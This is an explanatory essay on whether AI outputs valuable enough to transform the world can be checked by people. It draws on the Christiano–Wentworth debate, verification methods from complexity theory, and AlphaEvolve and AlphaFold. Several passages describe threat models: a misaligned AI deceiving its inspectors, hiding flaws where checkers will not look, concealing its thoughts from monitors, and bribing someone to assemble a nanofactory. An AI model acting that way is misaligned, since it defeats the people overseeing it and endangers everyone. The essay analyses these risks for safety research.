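# Whether AI outputs valuable enough to transform the world are dangerous because people cannot check them

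## What is the claim that useful AI outputs are dangerous because people cannot check them?

Some writers on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do great harm and how developers might prevent it, argue that an AI's work is dangerous for the same reason it is useful. In their view, an AI transforms the world by supplying knowledge people did not have, and people who lack that knowledge cannot tell in advance whether the AI's answer is sound. The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. They argue against an attractive plan in which a powerful AI proposes cures, machines and strategies, experts inspect each proposal, and people act only on the ones that pass.

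Soares gives the example of an AI-produced plan that engineers decode into instructions for making long strands of DNA. The strands supposedly code for a protein factory, which people could then use to build a nanofactory, a device that assembles other machines at the scale of molecules. Biologists could read every letter of the sequence and would still struggle to confirm that making this factory is "all and only" what the plan does. They would have to show that the strands yield a working factory and, harder still, rule out every other effect, including effects nobody has thought of.

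An output is anything an AI produces for use, such as an answer, a proof, a program, a plan or a design. An artifact is something that someone builds from an AI's design. The producer is the system that makes the output, and the checker is the person or system that decides whether to rely on it. Generation means producing an output that solves a problem. Verification, or checking, means establishing that an existing output has the properties its user needs. Verification is sometimes far easier than generation. For example, a person who could never guess the combination of a safe can try a proposed one in seconds, but Soares's biologists have no such quick test.

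### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which lists 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone by default. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In item 28, he argues that the AI is smarter than people in whatever domain they set it to work in, so it considers options they never consider, and they cannot trace all the consequences of its outputs by thinking about them. In item 29, he argues that an output has its real consequences only after passing through a huge environment that people only partly know, so they cannot tell whether the consequences are good by inspecting the output.

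In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance follows from the AI's usefulness. If people could already do the task, they would not need to wait for an AI. The AI must therefore supply knowledge they lack, at least that some sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Without that knowledge, people cannot work out for themselves everything the sequence will do. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose actions people could fully foresee would be "much weaker than humans in that domain". He adds that nobody could guarantee such foresight even about an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

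In item 36, Yudkowsky gives the example of showing people in the thirteenth century a complete and correct design for an air conditioner. They still would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits regularities they have not discovered, such as the relation between the pressure of a gas and its temperature. Yudkowsky calls this "magic". He applies the idea mainly to the human mind, where optical illusions and hypnosis already show people responding to stimuli in ways they poorly understand. He grants that even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might be unable to beat a person at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe.

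In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gave an earlier version of the example, set in the eleventh century, and described two ways an agent can outthink the people watching it. It may use strategies they would not have imagined, as a strong chess program does against a novice. In what he called the strong form, it may use strategies they would not recognise as successful even after seeing them. An eleventh-century householder could understand cooling a room with river water, but would not see a sketch of an air conditioner as a clever solution. The argument about checking requires the strong form, in which people cannot verify a strategy even when it is shown to them. Yudkowsky's example assumes that nobody has run the machine for the householder or explained it to him. Item 30 is similarly limited to what people can establish before anyone carries out the plan.

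### The argument in premises

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

1. A transformative output uses facts that people lack.
2. People who lack those facts cannot foresee all of the output's effects.
3. Relying on effects that one cannot foresee is dangerous if the producer may be mistaken or misaligned.
4. So, where the producer may be mistaken or misaligned, no output is both transformative and safe by virtue of a check.

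The premise about missing facts does not specify how much people don't know. Item 30 requires only that they don't know that a given sequence of actions works, and such a fact can be easy to confirm, like the combination of the safe. The air conditioner example involves deeper ignorance, because the checker does not know the laws that make the design work.

The premise about foresight depends heavily on the word "all". A checker only needs to know that no effect is disastrous, not what every effect is. But having no disastrous effects is a universal property, one that must hold in every case. A single example can prove an existential property, such as "this DNA makes a toxin", but not that "nothing this DNA does is harmful". A checker is also most likely to miss effects that work through unknown facts. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who answered Yudkowsky's list a week later, disputes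 this part of the argument, holding that checking is much easier than generation in virtually every field.

People rely every day on things they do not understand, so the premise about danger needs a reason why AI outputs would be worse. In the early items of the MIRI list, Yudkowsky argues that engineers normally learn from failures, but a failure with a sufficiently capable AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. In his example, a misaligned AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone, who does not know an AI is involved, to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a first nanofactory, which builds the weapons. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a hostile AI could do. Until the proteins are mixed, the scheme would look much like the helpful plan in Soares's example.

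The conclusion is only that people cannot make a transformative output safe by checking it. The output might still be safe because its producer is competent and well-intentioned, but then its users would be relying on what they know about the producer.

### Pivotal acts and valuable outputs in general

Yudkowsky's conclusion in item 30 covers fewer outputs than the premises above. It concerns the "pivotal act", his term for a single large action that stops anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example in the MIRI list is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He says he does not advocate this and uses it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take. He holds that any AI strong enough for a pivotal act is too strong for weakness alone to make it safe. An output that people could check and then safely use to carry out a pivotal act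 would avoid this problem, but he denies that one exists.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend), deliberately defines the term narrowly. The act must make a large positive difference a billion years later. Under this definition, curing cancer does not qualify, and neither does proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because neither would change the danger from later AI systems. An AI that copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed does qualify. Each researcher could do about 27 years of work in one calendar day, and the group could study alignment without the time pressure of a race.

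Arbital also describes an output that can be checked completely. An AI is confined so tightly that it can only output proofs, in a standard system of mathematical axioms, of theorems that people chose beforehand. A machine verifies each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Mathematicians might value this enormously. The entry says there is no obvious way to save the world with it, though a reader may think of one. The narrow claim therefore allows for many valuable, checkable outputs, as long as none of them is pivotal.

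Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI buried under a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless. To get a cure for cancer or a new technology from it, somebody has to act on what it produces. They imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. If she is to help it build things that no human could build alone, she will almost certainly have to do much that she doesn't fully understand, and she then acts as the AI's arms and legs. This can happen without the AI outwitting or manipulating her. They compare verifying that a superintelligence's invention does what its maker claims "and nothing else" to understanding a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick its inspectors.

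A cure for cancer is too small to count as a pivotal act under Arbital's definition, but Yudkowsky and Soares say a safely confined AI could not deliver one. If doctors could thoroughly check an AI's cure for cancer before giving it to anyone, the broad claim about valuable outputs would be false, but the narrow claim about pivotal acts would be unaffected. The numbered argument expresses the broad claim, and replacing "transformative" with "pivotal" would turn it into the narrow one.

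### Honest error and deception

The premise about danger covers both mistaken and misaligned producers, which pose different problems for a checker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two by what the AI knows. Under its definitions, an AI makes a mistake when it causes harm without realising it. For example, an AI running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. A misaligned AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong.

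They use "know" very broadly, to include an AI that has picked up an instinctive bias and one whose training has led it to believe honestly that some harmful action is good. Misalignment in their sense therefore includes deception but doesn't require a plot or any attempt to hide the harm.

A producer that is merely mistaken isn't trying to hide its flaws from the checker. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and they think mistakes are significantly less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm. A deceptive producer, however, can put its flaws where the checker will not look. In item 31 of the MIRI list, Yudkowsky warns that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people who inspect them, including about how intelligent it is. A producer is adversarial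 if it selects outputs for passing the check, whether or not they are sound.

The premises about missing facts and foresight apply to both cases because they don't depend on motive. The designer of the air conditioner may want only to help the people of the thirteenth century. Greater intelligence isn't necessary either. In his 2015 article, Yudkowsky noted that an AI could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them if it searched a part of the space of options that humans handle badly. A deceptive producer can also exploit people's ignorance, as in the comparison with the alien machine.

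### Three grounds for confidence

Checking an output is only one way to become confident in what an AI is about to do. Soares asks his readers to imagine that they are about to launch an AGI and are at least 50% confident that it will carry out a pivotal act and end the period of danger well. He then asks what could justify that confidence, and sorts the proposals he has seen into three rough groups.

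- **Evaluating the output.** People have reviewed the AI's plan so well that its motives no longer matter. Soares rejects this because people cannot reliably judge a plan of that power, and because a real plan branches as the AI learns from its own experiments, so that the reviewers would be approving decisions it has yet to make.
- **Understanding the AI's thinking.** People know how the AI arrived at its plan and can see that it never considered harming them. He rejects this because developers train AI systems instead of designing their parts, and so have very little grasp of what goes on inside.
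- **Precedent.** The AI has done many similar tasks and its developers have trained out the faults. He rejects this because he knows of no pivotal act that has safe analogues to practise on, and because an AI able to perform the real act could probably tell when it was only practising.

Soares thinks his case against understanding the AI's thinking is the weakest of the three. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe another worry about that approach. They fear that when a monitor raises an alarm about an AI's thoughts, engineers will retrain the AI until it hides its thoughts better and the alarms stop.

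Soares's rejection of precedent depends heavily on his stated assumption that early AGI systems will be in a position to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Many of his colleagues expect a slower transition in which no single AI could ever overpower everyone else. Soares admits that he has trouble picturing such a world and is not a good person to ask where confidence could come from in it.

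## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

Christiano thinks checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and he bases this view on practical experience of research and development. In his 2022 response to the MIRI list, he called it "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" to claim that people could not verify AI work such as contributions to alignment research.

He gave several examples in reply to a reader. A mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Recognising good software is easier than writing it, at least for someone who can use the program, ask for clear explanations and get good tests with it. Confirming that general relativity explains the known phenomena takes much less work than inventing the theory did. For an engineer who can run experiments on a chip or a quantum computer,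 confirming that it works is far easier than building one.

Several of these examples depend on running the artifact or questioning its maker. Christiano thinks the claim almost certainly holds for a chip that exists only as a design, but says he has less firsthand experience there. Item 30 of Yudkowsky's list is about that situation, where nobody has built anything yet.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth guesses that he and Christiano expect different things from AI mostly because they disagree about whether checking is generally easier than generating. If checking is generally easy, people can hand work to an AI and reject whatever is bad. But checking may be easier than generating and still be too hard. An answer that takes a million years to find and a thousand years to check is no use to anyone who must act this year.

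### Problems whose answers are quick to check

Computer scientists have a precise version of Christiano's intuition. They put a type of yes-or-no question in the class NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

For example, finding a factor of 8,633 between 2 and 90 may mean trying many candidates, but checking that 89 is a factor takes a single division, which gives 97 with no remainder. The gap is much wider for larger numbers. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, John D. Cook describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and much of the internet's security relies on this difference.

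The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without help. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is a biased sample. A problem is in NP only if its answers are easy to check, so the conjecture doesn't show how often real problems have that property. His example of a problem where generation is easier is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. One instruction to print "hello" is enough, but no method can correctly decide for every program whether it halts.

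Alan Turing's classic argument begins with the assumption that a program H can decide whether any given program halts. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of H's answer, running forever if H answers that D halts and halting if H answers that D runs forever. H is wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every property that depends only on what a program computes from its inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. No method can decide such a property correctly for all programs.

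The theorem still allows useful checkers. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato study checkers that answer "true" or "don't know". A checker is sound if it never answers "true" wrongly. They show that a sound checker cannot confirm every true claim unless the claims are trivial, so it must fail to approve some good programs.

They also compare checking a claim about a program, such as "this variable always stays between 1 and 5", with finding one. Anyone can turn a tool that finds such claims into an equally powerful checker by running it and seeing whether its result implies the claim being checked. When there are infinitely many possible claims, there is no general way to turn a checker into an equally powerful finder. This supports Christiano, although the result concerns what computers can do at all, not how long they take.

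### The argument between Christiano and Wentworth

Christiano answered Wentworth in the comments below the halting post by comparing the halting example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. He could do it easily by making a twelve-inch pile. If somebody brought him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall" to check it, so he would ask for a taller pile instead of measuring that one.

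He would treat programs the same way. If he asked for a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, he would send it back and ask for another, because it halts only if arithmetic is inconsistent. Rice's theorem guarantees that there are programs nobody can judge, but a customer need not accept one. A sound checker that can answer "don't know" works this way in practice.

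Websites use the same policy. Another commenter pointed out that most sites do not let visitors post raw HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify that the code is harmless. These sites accept a simpler format in which harmful content is much easier to rule out.

Wentworth replied that borderline cases were not the main difficulty. He argued that checking becomes harder than generation when there is an adversary, even an implicit one, because the check must then work for every possible input. An adversary looks for outputs that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it. Such an output would not look borderline, so nobody would send it back.

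He also thought Christiano's everyday examples depended on a tolerance for mistakes. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, he argued, because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if authors faced death for including an error, nobody would be competent to write papers either. For fraud, Christiano said, delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching the culprit.

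That standard makes sense when a missed flaw does limited damage and people can correct it afterwards. It is much less reassuring under Yudkowsky's assumption that one failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it. The two sides disagree about how much damage a missed flaw could do, as well as about how hard checking is.

Christiano agreed that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software. He attributed this to the "position of the interior", meaning that an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a defender must cover the whole program. Suppose a program has 10,000 parts and a reviewer can study only 500. The reviewer has a 5% chance of studying the part that contains a randomly placed flaw, and no chance if the attacker knows which 500 parts to avoid.

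A reviewer's job is much easier if somebody says which part to look at. Christiano's main point was that a correct claim about a flaw is usually easy to confirm, even if the flaw was hard to find. He challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after someone has identified it. Jan Leike makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* about a language model that points out possible bugs in another model's code.

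Wentworth thought the lack of such examples was very weak evidence, because when a flaw is hard to confirm even after someone points it out, people will mostly not realize they have encountered one. He suggested looking for examples in obfuscated code contests. He also cited the unreliability of juries as a sign that ordinary people often cannot tell when one lawyer has exposed a fault in the other's case. A third commenter doubted the jury example, because jurors may follow the arguments but misunderstand or ignore the official criteria.

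Christiano replied that people could look for a range of cases, such as flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. A person who claims to have found a software vulnerability can also settle a dispute about it by attacking the program and showing that the attack works. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

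Innocent mistakes can follow the same pattern. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method fails. Others could check Heawood's map far more easily than they could have found the flaw in Kempe's proof themselves.

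Even with Christiano's point, a user still doesn't know when to stop looking for flaws. As another commenter objected, an AI can point out a flaw, people can fix it, and the AI can point out the next one, but people want to know that no flaws remain. They can conclude that from the AI's silence only if they already trust it to report everything it finds.

### Existential and universal properties

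One commenter suggested that Christiano and Wentworth were each right about a different claim: that it is easier to confirm that a particular example is noteworthy than to find it, and that it is harder to do something for all inputs than for one.

Both claims follow from the difference between existential and universal properties. One bad input is enough to prove that a program has a flaw, but proving that it has none requires showing that it behaves correctly on every input. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so a billion successful runs leave almost all of them untested.

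NP is the class of existential questions whose examples are short and quick to check. The corresponding class of universal questions is co-NP. A short counterexample can disprove a false universal claim, but a true one may have no short proof. One commenter said that whether a plan is free of hidden, world-ending messages is closer to a co-NP question than an NP one, because seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to rule out such a message.

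Everyday judgements of quality often mix the two kinds of property. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a website such as Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though other people can quickly check that it works. A visitor can confirm in minutes that photographs load, but no amount of browsing would show that the site never leaks a private message.

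A claim about every possible case can still be easy to check if someone supplies the right evidence. Suppose a bakery earns one coin for each tray of bread or cakes. A tray of bread uses two bags of flour and one hour of oven time, and a tray of cakes uses one bag and two hours. The bakery has four bags and five hours. An AI proposes one tray of bread and two of cakes, which earn three coins, and claims that no plan can earn more.

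The baker can prove, without trying every plan, that no plan makes more than three trays. With x trays of bread and y trays of cakes, the flour limit is 2x + y ≤ 4 and the oven limit is x + 2y ≤ 5. Adding them gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y is at most 3. Cook notes that many optimisation problems come with certificates of this kind, and that a phone might be able to check a solution that took a powerful computer to find.

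Prime numbers have certificates too, although proving that a number is prime means ruling out every possible factor except 1 and itself. To show that 7 is prime, somebody can supply the number 3. Dividing the powers of 3 by 7 leaves the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which are all the numbers from 1 to 6. This could not happen if 7 had a factor between 1 and 7, because no power of 3 could leave that factor as its remainder. For a large prime, the checker needs to compute only a few well-chosen powers.

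Turing's argument shows that even a claim about infinitely many programs can have a short proof, but nobody knows how to find such a proof for every true universal claim. P ≠ NP is the universal claim that no quick algorithm solves the hardest problems in NP. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued that researchers have no viable approach to proving it, because a quick algorithm might work in ways that have nothing to do with searching for a solution.

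Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs about a related problem, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). If P turned out to equal NP and somebody found a practical method, checkers would benefit as well as producers, because computers could also settle the universal questions in co-NP quickly.

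### Checking a million numbers at once

In 1979 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check whether something holds in every case without going through the cases one by one. It checks the result of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To find one entry of the product of tables A and B, a computer multiplies the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adds up the results.

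If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries. Each entry takes 1,000 multiplications, so the schoolbook method takes about a billion steps. Faster methods exist, but Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, notes that the fastest known way to check the product without randomness takes as long as the fastest known way to compute it.

Suppose an AI supplies a table C and claims that it equals AB. The checker picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones. It computes B times r, then A times the result, and separately C times r. Each step takes about 10⁶ multiplications, for a total of about 3 × 10⁶. The checker accepts C if the two final lists agree.

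A correct C always passes, and the University of Washington's *lecture 13* explains why a wrong C passes with a chance of at most one half. If C is wrong, the table of differences between AB and C has at least one nonzero entry, which multiplies one of the random digits in r. Whatever the other digits are, at most one of that digit's two possible values can make the error cancel out.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the AI's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. If r is (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, and rejects the answer. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible lists for r expose the error.

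The checker can repeat the test with fresh random lists. Twenty repetitions take about 6 × 10⁷ steps, roughly a seventeenth as many as the schoolbook method. The chance that they all miss a wrong answer is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. This bound on the miss rate (the share of flawed outputs that a check wrongly passes) holds for every wrong table, even one that a hostile AI designed to pass.

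Ordinary spot checks are much weaker. In the same 3 × 10⁶ steps, a checker could recompute 3,000 of the million entries. If only one entry is wrong, the chance of finding it is 0.3%, compared with at least 50% for Freivalds's check. The random combination in Freivalds's check makes a single error likely to show up in the result, which removes much of the attacker's advantage that Christiano described.

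But the checker must not reveal r until the AI has committed to C. In the small example, if the AI had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could put anything in the second column and still pass the check.

### Proofs from a dishonest prover

Interactive proofs extend this use of randomness to a much wider range of claims. A prover, which may be dishonest, tries to convince a checker of a claim by answering a series of questions. According to Justin Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs*, an honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim, and the checker must catch a lying prover with high probability, even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

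Suppose a machine has 100 on-off switches, which allow about 10³⁰ settings, and an AI claims that no setting triggers a fault. To use the sum-check protocol, the checker writes the fault condition as a polynomial g, an expression built from additions and multiplications. It equals 1 for settings that trigger the fault and 0 for all others, so the AI is claiming that g adds up to 0 over all settings. Assume that no switch appears in g to a power higher than three. The checker and the AI do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by a fixed prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰.

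1. The AI sends a polynomial h that contains only the first switch. It is supposed to be the sum of g over all settings of the other 99 switches. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) equals the claimed total, 0.
2. If the claimed total is false and h passes this test, h must differ from the true polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most three values. The checker puts a random number in place of the first switch, and the false h then almost certainly gives a false value.
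3. The AI must defend that value as the sum over the remaining 99 switches, so they repeat the procedure with the next switch.
4. After 100 rounds, a random number stands in place of every switch. The checker works out g for those numbers and compares the result with the AI's last value.

The chance that a lie goes undetected through all 100 rounds is below 1 in 10²⁷. The checker has confirmed that a property holds in all 10³⁰ cases by computing g once and reading 100 short messages. Greater intelligence doesn't help the liar, because the bound depends on random numbers the liar cannot predict.

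Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff, Noam Nisan and Adi Shamir showed that interactive proofs can check answers to exactly those questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Thaler's *Modern Verifiable Computation* lists this result as IP = PSPACE. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length, which requires an answer to every possible reply. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that checking whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world is roughly this type of problem.

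In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes out the whole proof instead of answering the checker's questions, using a special format that spreads any flaw through the text. For any claim in NP, a checker that reads a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols will catch a false claim at least half the time, however long the proof is. Repeating the test makes a miss less likely, as in Freivalds's check. The prover must fix the text before it knows where the checker will look.

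Some related methods, which *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler 2023) calls arguments, give a weaker guarantee. A false statement may have a "proof" that passes the check, but finding it would take an enormous amount of computing power. A checker who relies on an argument therefore assumes that the AI cannot do a particular kind of computation, and this assumption is less safe for a superintelligence than for a person.

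All these methods need a formal statement of the claim. The checker of the 100 switches could start only because somebody had expressed "fault" as a polynomial. Nobody can write one for "this DNA does nothing harmful" in Soares's example, since it would have to describe the cells, the laboratory and the world outside. Proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step, also need a formal statement. The Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* explained in November 2026 that such a program confirms the statement somebody typed in, and people must still check that this statement matches the real problem.

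They also need a prover that can supply the evidence. The bound on lying holds even for a prover with unlimited computing power, but an honest prover may need enormous computing power too. If the AI in the switch example knew no shortcut, it would have to add up g over all 10³⁰ settings to compute its messages, which would take more than 30 trillion years at a billion settings a second. The prover needs less computation for a claim in NP, because it can mechanically convert an ordinary short proof. But an AI that has learned from experience which designs tend to work may be right about a new design without having a proof to convert.

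## Must a valuable output contain something its users cannot check?

People can often confirm a fact once somebody tells them, as with the combination of the safe, so the premise about missing facts doesn't by itself establish the premise about foresight. The argument also requires that people be unable to confirm the missing facts even after an AI supplies them.

Whether users can check an output depends on the output and on what they need to know about it. Some outputs are checkable on receipt, by reading or calculation. Others are checkable only by trial, which means running an experiment or using the output and measuring what happens. The rest are uncheckable in time, because no calculation settles whether they are good and the results arrive only after people have committed themselves. An output that needs a trial counts against item 30 of Yudkowsky's list only if people can first run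 the trial safely on a small scale.

### Outputs that people can check on receipt

In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving computer programs, a language model proposes changes to a program, a scoring program supplied by the user rates each version, and the better versions become the starting point for further changes. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's method needs 49, and for 56 years nobody had beaten it with a method that also works on larger tables divided into blocks. The saving grows with the size of the table. For tables with n rows and columns, the work grows roughly as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807.

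Checking that the method works for every pair of tables takes only school algebra. Strassen's method for 2×2 tables shows how. Two of its seven multiplications are (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ and a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), and their sum should equal the top right entry of the product. When the sum is expanded, a₁₁b₂₂ cancels, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the definition of that entry, whatever the numbers are. For 4×4 tables, the same expansion gives 4,096 coefficients, of which 64 must equal 1 and the rest 0. A computer can confirm this almost instantly.

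The algebra shows that the algorithm is correct, but only a search of everything published could show that it is new. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the first method to find such an algorithm. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) convert AlphaEvolve's algorithm into an equivalent one that needs no complex numbers, and they mention in a footnote that somebody had announced a similar result earlier.

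AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres in eleven dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Anyone can check it by computing the distances between the 175,528 pairs. Showing that no arrangement of 594 exists would mean proving a claim about every possible arrangement, which is much harder. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that it is built to find good examples, not to prove limits on all possible examples.

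These results contained facts that people lacked, and people could still check them, but the results are not transformative. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at finding things that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to look for. They doubt it is the right tool where progress needs a deep new insight. Their judgement is about one search system in 2025, not AI mathematics in general.

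### Outputs that people can check only by trial

Google's data centres assign computing jobs to machines, and a poor assignment can use up a machine's memory while its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve produced a new formula, a few lines long, that ranks the machines by combining the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take with the share of its free memory. An engineer could read the whole formula and still not know whether it would waste less capacity than the old one.

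Google's engineers did not need to foresee everything the formula would do, because they could test it. They scored candidate formulas in a simulator that used past workloads, and tested the best one on recent workloads that the search had not used. They then deployed it across the company's machines, where Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The engineers had also limited the damage a bad formula could do by having it rank only machines that the existing system had already found able to run the job.

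Researchers test AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, by comparing its output with laboratory measurements. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and a biologist cannot tell whether a shape is right by looking at it. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record the brightness of the scattered rays, but this leaves out part of the information needed to reconstruct the shape. They can often recover the missing information by using a model of a similar shape. This typically works well only if the model's atoms are within about 1.5 ångströms of their real positions, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

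*AlphaFold two years on* describes a test on 215 recent structures that researchers had originally determined by a harder experimental route, probably because no available model was close enough. AlphaFold's predictions were close enough in 208 cases. In tests reported in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, the typical gap between prediction and laboratory structure was 1.0 ångström for crystallography and 2.5 for cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules. The gap fell to 0.7 and 1.6 when researchers rebuilt the predictions to fit their experimental data and ran AlphaFold again with the rebuilt versions.

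Even so, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) argue in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that the predictions speed up laboratory work but do not replace it. A biologist who confirms every prediction in the laboratory saves only part of the work. To save the rest, she has to use unchecked predictions, judging their reliability by how accurate earlier ones were.

People can also disagree about what a trial showed. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Computer calculations had proposed the compounds, and software interpreted the X-ray patterns of the powders the robots made. The following year, a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reviewed the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought that about two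 thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The calculations had given each element its own position, which made these known compounds look new.

### Outputs that people must rely on before they can check them

People often have no time to test strategic advice before acting on it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI developer asking its AI for an overall plan for building AGI. The plan appeals to the developer's mistaken beliefs about AI, so it looks good but later fails. People can eventually judge a business strategy by whether it makes money, but that may take years.

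There may never be a result to check philosophical advice against. Carlsmith, a philosopher, finds current AI systems decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and helpful in thinking through problems. His evidence is his own reading of what they write.

Whether users can check an output depends partly on how soon they must act on it. Wei gives the example of a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a general population. A health ministry may be able to wait for the trial, but someone who must choose what to eat this month has to decide without the results.

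### Are the successes a selected sample?

The examples from mathematics and computing may not be representative of valuable outputs in general. Wei proposed in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, which he calls "verifier's law".

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Computers can check many solutions at the same time.
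- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

His explanation is that a neural network learns through a very large number of small adjustments, and the developers' software uses a fast, accurate check to work out which way to make each one. AlphaEvolve is his main example. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. He also expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to check than at others.

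If Wei is right, AI's best-known successes are checkable because developers needed a check to produce them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) makes a similar point about systems like AlphaEvolve, which work only in areas of science where somebody can supply an automatic evaluator. Complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science often have no evaluator that is both clear and easy to run. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore poor evidence that people will be able to check an AI's cure for ageing, since they all come from areas where an automatic check was available.

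The evidence for the law has a similar weakness. Wei points out that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to mark, and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a hard-to-mark benchmark would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore don't show how well AI does at tasks that are hard to check.

A task that people cannot check in time today may also become checkable later. Wei notes that people can do some of the work in advance, for example by writing thorough tests for a program, so that each new attempt takes little effort to check.

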